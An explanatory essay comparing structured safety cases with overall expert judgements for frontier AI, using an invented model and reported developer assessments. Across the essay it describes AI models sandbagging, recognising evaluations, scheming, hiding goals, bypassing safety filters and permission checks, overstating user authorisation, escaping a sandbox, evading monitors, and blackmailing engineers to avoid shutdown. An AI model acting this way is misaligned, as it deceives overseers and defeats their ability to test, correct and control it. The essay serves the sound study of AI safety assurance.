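# Safety cases for advanced AI and overall judgements from many lines of evidence

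## The decision and the two ways of supporting it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations have long required them. Since about 2024, researchers and AI companies have tried to adapt the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The main alternative is an overall judgement, in which people who know the system weigh many lines of evidence together and reach a conclusion about its safety without stating an argument from the evidence to the conclusion. A line of evidence is a separate source of support for or against safety, such as a test series, an expert review or a period of use.

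Safety cases and overall judgements are both ways of supporting a decision. An AI developer usually decides first whether its own staff may use a new model, and later whether customers may. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made both decisions in early 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks), early signs of strong capabilities worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got access on 24 February. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and the company released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work.

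By the end of that year the second step had become much harder. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate inside both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued for an even earlier decision, with developers required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

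### An invented model with five findings

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Larch, which writes software and carries out long tasks on its own. The developer wants 500 engineers to use Larch inside the company for six months, and to sell access to it after that. It has five findings, all favourable:

- In capability tests, Larch attempted 40 simulated tasks that required it to break out of a restricted computer environment, and completed none.
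- Outside testers spent three weeks trying to provoke Larch into sabotaging code or leaking secrets, and failed.
- In an alignment assessment, the developer put Larch through 2,000 simulated situations in which cheating or disobedience would pay, and reviewers found no serious misconduct.
- Three earlier models, which the developer trained in much the same way, have been in use for 18 months without a serious incident.
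- Fifty engineers tried Larch for four weeks while automated monitors read its activity logs, and no alarm held up on inspection.

To make a safety case, the developer would first write down a top-level claim. For example, it might claim that over six months of internal use, under the planned access limits and monitoring, the chance that Larch corrupts the company's safety research or escapes the company's control is below 1 in 1,000. The developer would then have to show where each finding fits under that claim and why. The capability tests, for instance, would support a smaller claim that Larch cannot break out of its restricted environment, but only together with a further claim that Larch was doing its best in the tests. If nobody can support the further claim, any reader can see that this part of the argument is incomplete.

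To form an overall judgement, a panel of senior staff would read the same five findings, question the people who produced them, and consider how likely such a record would be if Larch were dangerous. They might give a lot of weight to the four weeks of early use, because some of them had worked with Larch, and discount the evidence from earlier models because Larch is much more capable. They would conclude that the risk is low. Nobody would write out the steps from the findings to that conclusion, and another panel with the same findings might reach a different one.

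Larch's findings resemble the evidence in a real case. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, drew on an alignment audit, pilot use inside the company, checks on training data and training environments, experience with prior models, and tests of the model's capacity for covert action. The company integrated all of these "into an overall picture". Like Larch's panel, it discounted some of the evidence, giving the good record of earlier models less weight than before because the jump in capability from the previous model was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that its broader finding of low catastrophic risk "involves judgment calls". The model had reached the top of many of the most objective tests, which left the company with noisy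 trends and the impressions of internal users.

### The basic terms

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list three things needed to demonstrate safety: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "Larch cannot break out of its restricted environment". Evidence consists of observable facts that bear on the claim, here the record of 40 failed attempts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Because the attempts were made in simulated tasks, the argument needs the further premises that the company's real systems are at least as hard to break out of as the simulated ones, and that Larch was trying.

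ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for writers of safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Here, a hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, though ISO/IEC uses the word only for the potential source of harm and calls the event a "hazardous event". If Larch holds a password that would let it alter the results of safety experiments, that is a hazard, and so is the act of altering them. The harm comes later, when the company trusts the false results and releases something dangerous.

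Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Larch might delete a day's work about once a month, which is likely and mild, or corrupt the safety research, which is unlikely and grave. Ranking these risks requires both probability and severity. Acceptable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context. ISO/IEC treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms and ties the level to "the current values of society". Larch's developer might accept losing a day's work each month in return for faster programming, but refuse a 1 in 100 chance of corrupted research. Some risk nearly always remains after every precaution. This is called residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a training method that, according to OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research,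 cut the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users would reject. Larch may pursue exactly the engineer's aim, a program that passes its tests, and still use a password it came across to get round a block. The misconduct that Anthropic described in Mythos Preview was mostly of this sort. The model took misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions also engaged in active concealment. Anthropic was more worried about a model that hid coherent goals of its own, but did not believe it had built one. It distinguished several ways misalignment could arise. For example, training might reward a bad habit directly, or a narrow bad habit might spread into different and more dangerous behaviour.

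Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves in the test. Larch might notice that the company in a simulated situation has no real customers, and behave better than it would in real work. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words, so a person reading its written reasoning could miss it. Three of Larch's five findings come from tests, so evaluation awareness could make all three unreliable at once.

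### What the word "safe" leaves open

In its guide for writers of standards, ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so "Larch is safe" can be checked only once someone names the harm, the setting, the period and the tolerated level of risk. The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which no product is. It advises writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

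Definitions of catastrophic harm vary. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) illustrates "catastrophic" with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An earlier proposal by Clymer and colleagues, which Feakins and colleagues discuss, sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic uses a definition that includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident, or a billion dollars of damage. An accident that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under Anthropic's definition, but its death toll would fall short of the other two figures. Two developers could therefore both report a low risk of catastrophe and mean different things. Analyses also tend to leave out harms below the threshold. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only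 once billions of dollars are at stake, and who gets to decide that.

Internal use carries less risk of misuse by outsiders than release does, because release gives them access to the model. For misalignment the order may well be reversed, because inside the company a model works on research code and on the training of its successors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, claims that catastrophic harm through misalignment is less likely from external use than from internal use. Safeguards also differ between the settings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) for the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment. Showing that Larch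 is safe for the 500 engineers to use therefore doesn't establish that it is safe to release to the public.

Leaving out the time period can hide a large difference in risk. If the chance of serious harm is 1 in 1,000 per week, and the weeks are independent, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.999⁵², or about 5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if the original figure is per year. Models also improve after release as people find better tools and prompts for them. In Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, the developer builds in a margin for a year of such improvement and must write a new case once improvements have used up the margin.

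Under the same sketch, a risk exceeds the tolerated level if the system has a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Larch's 40 tests are far too few to support a figure that small. Developers more often describe risk in words. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The rating helps show the direction of change, but a reader would also need a figure for each word and a maximum acceptable risk to base a decision on it.

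### Evidence, clarity and the burden of proof

People who argue about safety cases often confuse three questions: how strong the evidence is, how clearly someone has set out the reasoning, and who bears the burden of proof. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

Anthropic's August risk report sets out its reasoning on misalignment as eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's account on the forum LessWrong, traces how the company divided the risk into types of misalignment and treated each as a product of three terms. The clear outline made weak points easy to find, and the reader still thought many of the arguments "hand-wavy". In the reader's view, the claim that the eight listed routes to harm were enough rested essentially on staff having thought hard and found no others. The reader also noted that much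 of the rest depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Without that claim, the absence of observed misconduct would be weak evidence of safety.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commentator trusts Anthropic's decision to release a model partly from having used it, and partly because the company refers to a preponderance of evidence, much of which did not fit in the system card. That evidence may be very strong, but outsiders cannot tell. The commentator also wonders whether a company that had released a deceptive model by mistake would have published much the same document.

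Buhl and colleagues build the burden of proof into the safety case by counting the system as unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. *Safety Cases Explained*, a forum introduction, contrasts the tester's question, "did we find problems?", with the question of whether anyone can prove the AI safe. "Prove" is too strong, since evidence rarely settles such claims for certain. Each of the five findings on Larch is that no problem was found. That may be enough if the default is to release the model, but if the default is to hold it back, the developer has to explain why the tests and monitors would probably have caught a dangerous Larch.

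A panel making an overall judgement can also start from "no". When Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied" with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That puts the burden on showing progress without prescribing the form of the argument. It also lets the company judge its own progress, and some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Safety cases carry a similar risk, because a developer could write a flawless one for a board that had already fixed the launch date.

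Safety cases and overall judgements are the two ends of a range. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the standard notations allow an argument with a clear structure at the top and unstructured portions further down. The institute was unsure how much structure suits AI, and expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate however much structure there was. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview split the problem into whether the model would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed, then weighed all the evidence on each question together. Larch's developer could similarly argue step by step that the access limits would stop Larch from altering research data, since engineers can check each limit, and leave a panel to judge whether Larch has aims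 of its own.

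## What makes an argument a safety case

The widely cited definition of a safety case as a structured argument supported by evidence comes from British defence procurement. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) requires a contractor's argument to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe, though only "for a given application in a given environment". The ministry kept this wording in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of its ASEMS guidance for staff who buy and manage equipment.

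### The parts of a safety case

The words about application and environment matter because nobody can argue that something is safe without first saying what it is for. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, illustrates this by inviting the reader to argue for the safety of a house brick.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through the safety case for an insulin pump. The top-level claim, which the whole case sets out to establish, is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Three notes on context define its terms. "The pump" means the device described in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. "Routine use" means following the user's guide to treat the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. British regulators use that phrase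 for a risk that has been reduced until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Hawkins then breaks the top-level claim into three smaller ones, that the maker has dealt adequately with the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A warrant is the reason a set of smaller claims, or a piece of evidence, supports the claim above it. Here the warrant is that these three hazards, taken from the maker's hazard log, are the only credible ones. If the log left out electric shock, all three smaller claims could be true of a dangerous pump. In Kelly's experience of reviewing safety cases, writers often neglect warrants. They supply hundreds of pages of failure analysis and leave the reader to guess how it relates to the safety objectives.

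Some premises have no evidence behind them yet. For example, Larch's developer might assume that engineers will not give the model new passwords during the six months. The ministry accepts such assumptions, especially early in a project, but under ASEMS people with direct knowledge of the subject should review them well before the final report. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would make a claim false or its support inadequate, such as the possibility that Larch recognised the breakout tests and failed them on purpose. The ministry wants staff to look for defeaters throughout the system's life by challenging the evidence and arguments "in an attempt to refute them".

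It also ranks deductive arguments, whose conclusion is already implicit in the evidence, above inductive ones, which extrapolate beyond the evidence, and puts arguments that need expert testimony or an appeal to custom last. So the opinion of Larch's panel could be part of a safety case, but as the least preferred kind of support, and the developer would have to show which claim it supports.

Work on a safety case also continues throughout the system's life, from concept to disposal, and the safety case report that officials sign is only a summary at one date. Accidents, new uses, changed surroundings and major changes in technology all call for a revision. An AI model may get new tools and new users every few weeks, which is why *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) proposes linking safety claims to live measurements in a continuous evaluation pipeline. If Larch's safety case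 relied on monitors catching 95 per cent of planted violations and the rate fell to 80 per cent, the developer would know that week that the claim no longer held.

### Two notations and their common source

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), build on a model that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out in the 1950s. The model suits arguments that, like most safety arguments, make a conclusion probable without proving it. In Toulmin's model, a warrant links data to the claim they support, and backing gives grounds for believing the warrant. A qualifier expresses how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal describes circumstances in which the claim would fail.

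Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the 1990s. A GSN diagram starts with a goal, which is a claim, and leads down through strategies and smaller goals to "solutions", GSN's term for evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications appear beside the elements they concern, and a symbol marks goals that still lack support. Kelly lists the Eurofighter's avionics and London Underground's Jubilee line extension among GSN's uses.

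CAE has fewer symbols. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a page by its inventors, Adelard, includes an example claim as small as "Unit testing is complete". An argument node explains the step between a claim and its support. A decomposition splits a claim into parts, while a substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. Larch's breakout tests involve a substitution, because the developer uses simulated systems in place of the company's real ones.

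Both notations can now show defeaters. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), the third version of the GSN rules, allows arguments that challenge other arguments. In a formal description of GSN by the research institute fortiss, a defeater can attack any element, including an assumption or a note on context. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) adds defeaters to CAE. The table below expresses one of the findings on Larch in all three vocabularies, whose terms correspond only roughly.

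| Toulmin | Example | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Larch cannot break out of its restricted environment | Goal | Claim |
| Data | 40 failed attempts in simulated tasks | Solution | Evidence |
| Warrant | The real systems are at least as hard to break out of as the simulated ones | Strategy or justification | Argument, often with a side-claim |
| Backing | Security engineers' comparison of the two | Separate confidence argument | Evidence for the side-claim |
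| Qualifier | "Very probably" | Wording of the goal | Wording of the claim |
| Rebuttal | Larch may have failed on purpose | Defeater | Defeater |

### A cyber safety case from top to bottom

An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE to set out an inability argument about cyberattacks, which a developer could fill in for a particular model.

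A complete safety case would begin with the claim that the system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues only outline how that claim would divide into narrower claims about cyber risk, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and other risks. The warrant is that the list covers every major kind of risk, and that several risks, each acceptable alone, do not add up to an unacceptable one. They set no numerical limit on risk because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test results to one.

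The claim about cyber risk splits into one about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and one about novel attacks. The warrant for this split is purely logical, since every attack is one or the other. A developer cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the claim about novel attacks rests on monitoring after release and on procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline. The paper names two defeaters: harm may arrive before anyone can react, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

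Conventional attacks divide further into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is an amateur with some technical knowledge, such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Developers need to examine at least the easiest routes to serious harm. The reasoning is that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that whatever is hard for people is also hard for models, which is not always true.

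A developer cannot test the claim by having an amateur attack a real power grid, so it replaces the claim about infrastructure with one about proxy tasks. Here these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests the discovery of flaws and the other their exploitation. The warrant is that failure in the exercises predicts failure against real infrastructure, and that the pass mark matches what an apprentice can do. To support it, the developer needs expert opinion or experiments with real people. Suppose apprentices solve 20 of 50 exercises, amateurs with only a search engine solve 8, and amateurs with the model solve 11. The amateurs with the model are still well short of the apprentices. One defeater is that evaluators under pressure to release a model may choose exercises it does badly on.

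The bottom level of the argument is the score itself, 11 out of 50, which an independent review checks for mistakes. Another warrant links the score to the claim above: the testers got as much out of the model as the attacker could. With better prompts, extra tools and training on similar exercises, the 11 might become 22, and the claim would fail. For the most demanding standard of testing, Goemans and colleagues want several rounds of such improvements, until further effort brings little gain. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. Their main safeguard against it is fine-tuning, or further training, on worked solutions, though they warn that this can fail if the solutions are poor. In 2024 they thought that current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

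Recent models are too capable for the template. Claude Mythos Preview can exploit unknown flaws unaided, which puts it far beyond an apprentice, so its developer could not truthfully have made the claim about the amateur. Inability arguments may still hold for other harms. The template is outdated as a prediction about models, but it still shows that getting from a test score to a claim about the world takes at least five warrants, each of which a critic can attack separately.

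### What is and is not a safety case

Developers publish several kinds of document that resemble safety cases, including system cards. A system card for Larch would report the five findings and describe the safeguards, but readers would have to judge whether these were enough. A system card could include a safety case, but discussing safety is not sufficient to make the card a safety case.

A developer who follows a compliance checklist relies on a safety argument that someone else has made. Kelly describes prescriptive requirements as a third party's expression of a high-level safety argument, in which meeting the requirements implies some degree of safety. Larch's developer could tick every box on a checklist written for ordinary software, but the people who wrote it would have had no reason to consider a program that might deceive its testers.

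A company's safety framework states which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards in models that may not exist yet. Feakins and colleagues compare the levels in these frameworks to the safety integrity levels used in other industries, which set how much a protective measure must reduce a risk. A safety case can take its threshold from a framework, but it still has to show that a given model stays below that threshold.

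A bare risk estimate, such as "below 1 in 1,000", is at most a claim. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record all the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind their estimates, so that others can reconstruct the estimates. Once Larch's developer had recorded these and explained why the method suited the system, the estimate could serve as one part of a safety case.

Suppose the developer draws a GSN diagram with 60 boxes but leaves the bottom ones, where the evidence belongs, empty. Habli and Kelly (2007) argue in *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases* that the integrity of a safety case depends mainly on the quality of its reasoning and the trustworthiness of its evidence. By that standard, the diagram is a plan for a safety case. It may help the developer decide what evidence to collect, but it doesn't support a decision to use Larch.

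An argument in plain prose can meet the definition without a diagram. In *Safety Case Notations*, Holloway rewrote a GSN argument for an industrial control system in five text-based styles. The prose version deals with three hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, shows that the designers have eliminated the first. Fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine, puts the chance of the second, a catastrophic hazard, below the limit for such hazards of one in a million per year. It puts the chance of the third, which is less severe, below the limit of one in a thousand. The prose version loses nothing from the original, and a reader can see which evidence belongs to which hazard. Holloway reports that in earlier work, the most cogent and readable safety case was written in prose.

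A third puzzle is whether an argument that a system is not safe enough can count as a safety case. Read literally, the British definition covers only arguments that a system is safe, and Kelly notes that people sometimes treat having a safety case as equivalent to being acceptably safe. Yet ASEMS counts "not safe enough" as a valid outcome, which the report should state clearly along with the shortfalls. The ministry's practice is the better guide, because if only favourable arguments counted, anyone asked to write a safety case would know its conclusion before looking at the evidence.

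### The objection from safety engineering

Several researchers have published "sketches" of safety cases for AI, which are partial arguments that don't address a particular model. Feakins and colleagues object that these sketches use the name of an established practice but leave out much of its method. Researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to aviation or nuclear power, but that justification no longer holds if the AI versions drop the techniques those industries rely on.

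Their main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing alarming, and argues that it can therefore be deployed. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and testing is only one of many steps. The corresponding decisions for an AI model include what to leave out of its training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot read. None of the five findings on Larch records a choice in training that made the model safer.

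A smaller complaint is that the cyber template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, with no argument in between. The critics are right that something is missing, although the notation doesn't require it. In NASA's account of CAE, the argument element is optional, though often good practice. But getting from "we will watch for new attacks" to "the model poses no risk of new attacks" requires the further premise that the developer would react before the harm was done, and Goemans and colleagues themselves list that as a doubt.

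Feakins and colleagues offer a GSN case study as an alternative. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events are listed under this goal: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The case study also works through the weapons risk in the order that safety engineers prefer. The developer would first try to eliminate the hazard, but the training data are too vast to remove every dangerous text. Training on human feedback reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Adding guardrails and training the model to reason about safety rules reduce it further. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept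 the remaining risk, including side effects such as the model flattering users more.

This is a fuller account of how a developer might make a model safer, but it too is a sketch. It covers two of many hazards, and its evidence comes from published research rather than records from one actual system. It is also more convincing about weapons than about deception. A developer can check which documents it removed from the training data, but the connection between a training decision and a hidden aim is much less certain, and a successful deceiver would also behave well at every stage.

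Habli, one of the three critics, had already helped to propose a larger structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Its arguments should be balanced (weighing safety openly against values such as fairness and human autonomy), integrated (connecting technical claims to the social setting) and grounded (keeping to established practice in managing hazards). The structure has four linked arguments, which cover ethics, the wider system, single-purpose models and general-purpose models. Work on frontier AI has mostly been limited to the last of these. But making a biological weapon with a model's help also takes someone with hostile intentions and the necessary materials, so part of the argument has to be about the world outside the model. For Larch, the system argument would cover the engineers who approve its work and whether they feel free to reject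 it.

Researchers who write sketches can reply that they meant them as research tools, and a template about a hypothetical model can hardly include that model's design history. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not claim a safety case like their sketch would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. Goemans and colleagues called their template a proof of concept and doubted that anyone could yet produce a full safety case for a frontier model. They wanted to make explicit an argument that developers were already implying when they cited test results. Writing it out also showed them what was missing, including good experiments on how much a model helps people with little training.

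The reply works for a researcher discussing a hypothetical model, but not for a company that uses the same kind of argument to justify releasing a real model. If Larch's developer filled in the cyber template, the scores would come from a model with an actual training history, and a regulator could fairly ask to see that history.

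## What an overall judgement from many lines of evidence is

A panel forming an overall judgement of Larch could also read its training history, without having to decide where the history belongs in an argument. The panel may record every finding and every doubt. Its conclusion is still an overall judgement, because the panel doesn't state the warrant connecting them to the claim that Larch is safe enough.

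There is a reasonable argument for trusting such a conclusion, even though each of Larch's five findings is weak alone. The simulated breakout tasks may be harder than the real ones, and three weeks may have been too short for the outside testers. The 2,000 simulated situations may leave out the one that matters. The earlier models may have been too weak to do damage, and the monitors may look for the wrong signs. But these would be different mistakes, made mostly by different people. We would expect five favourable findings if Larch is safe. For Larch to be dangerous, five things must have gone wrong separately, all in the direction that hides the danger, which is much less likely than any one of them going wrong.

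The argument fails if the lines of evidence share a common cause, meaning one fact that can make several apparently separate lines misleading at once. For example, if Larch recognises tests, it could pass several of them while being unsafe, without any unlikely coincidence. A panel that relies on agreement between lines of evidence therefore has to look hard for explanations other than safety.

### Four degrees of order

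Overall judgements differ in how much of the reasoning people write down. At one extreme, the judgement is an unrecorded impression. The panel meets, talks for two hours and approves Larch, and the only record is the approval. The members may be right, but nobody can find out later what they relied on.

More often, a verdict follows a list of findings. The panel reports its five findings and says it considers the risk low. A critic can now dispute a finding or point out a missing one, but cannot tell how much difference that would make, such as whether one successful attack by the outside testers would have changed "low" to "moderate".

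A panel can also score findings against fixed criteria, as experts do when they classify substances as causes of cancer. Suppose Larch's panel agrees before the tests to award each finding up to two points under written rules, and to approve internal use at eight points out of ten. Larch gets full marks for the breakout tests, the outside testing and the trial use, and one point each for the alignment assessment and the earlier models, for a total of eight. The panel cannot quietly lower the pass mark after seeing the results. But it still used judgement in writing the rules, and adding up points treats the findings as separate even if a common cause affects three of them.

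The most orderly version splits the risk into parts and estimates each by judgement, as Anthropic does in its recent risk reports. Larch's panel might put the chance that Larch has seriously harmful aims at 2 per cent, the chance that it would then act on them within six months at 20 per cent, and the chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it at 10 per cent. The product is 1 in 2,500, below the developer's limit of 1 in 1,000. If a critic persuades the panel to raise the first estimate to 10 per cent, the result becomes 1 in 500 and Larch fails. The multiplication is a stated argument, which makes this partly a safety case, but each of the three estimates is still an overall judgement.

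### From findings to verdict in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. It consists mostly of findings followed by verdicts. Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and reviews meant to find out whether the model is misaligned, fills about fifty pages.

The assessment starts with how the model behaved in use. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. An outside tester also saw the model exploit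 a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

An automated audit of the model's behaviour follows a review of training data, and its results are largely comparative. Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. It cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task.

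The later parts of the assessment affect how much to trust the rest. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, looked for sandbagging and tested abilities that would help a model evade its safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

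The verdict on catastrophic risk, "low rather than very low", appears in a different chapter, where the update on alignment risk takes up about three pages. It revises the verdict in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which called the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's summary of the new card attributes the change only to the cybersecurity incidents, not to any of the new findings. The summary does not show how much worse the audit results would have had to be to change the rating again.

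Evaluation awareness makes the audit harder to weigh. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the figures for Mythos 5.2, the upgrade that followed in November. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a panel does not know whether to discount the audit slightly or almost entirely. This problem affects records of real use less, which is a good reason to collect both.

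### How OpenAI's advisory group reaches a determination

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the judgement to a named body and specifies what that body reads. The framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and one at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat.

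Before a deployment, staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that signal a model may have reached one of these levels. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. The scores alone don't settle the group's determination, which also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI gives the soundness of the test methods as an example of such evidence.

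For a model that has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, how well they work, and the residual risk. This part of the procedure is closer to a safety case. OpenAI suggests showing that each plausible known route to harm is addressed by at least one claim from a short list. For harm by a misaligned model, the list includes the claims that the model cannot act autonomously, that it reliably follows instructions, and that human and AI overseers would detect and prevent the harm. The group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI does not define this standard numerically.

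The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. Leadership may also act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded from further evidence and tests that Astra had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The framework's 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

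OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the wording about holistic judgement but adds some discipline. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It also commits to documenting why it accepts a residual risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold, which are equivalent to defeaters in a safety case.

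### The argument for many imperfect checks

In *Putting up Bumpers* (April 2025), Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman makes the main argument for relying on such checks before anyone can offer a principled case that a model is aligned. He compares the developer to a child bowling with bumpers blocking the gutters, so that even a badly aimed ball reaches the pins. The bumpers are methods of detecting misalignment, such as studying a model's internal activity, provoking it to misbehave and monitoring it after release. His argument concerns early systems that match human experts in at least some important fields.

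The developer audits a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. Once the warning signs stop, it begins to use and release the model while monitoring it closely, and it looks for the cause of any new warning sign. If attempts keep failing in the same way, it changes plans.

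Bowman defends four premises:

- Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model, so developers need the checks.
- Existing training methods can probably produce an aligned model, at least under ideal conditions, so it is worth trying again after a failure.
- Nobody is likely to understand misalignment well enough in the short term to predict whether a given attempt will succeed.
- If a model is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time.

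The plan depends most on the last premise. In support of it, Bowman wrote that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people might not know about a case that escaped every test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) does report that checks found several problems in Claude 4, the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. One was a tendency toward seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas like those in which models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

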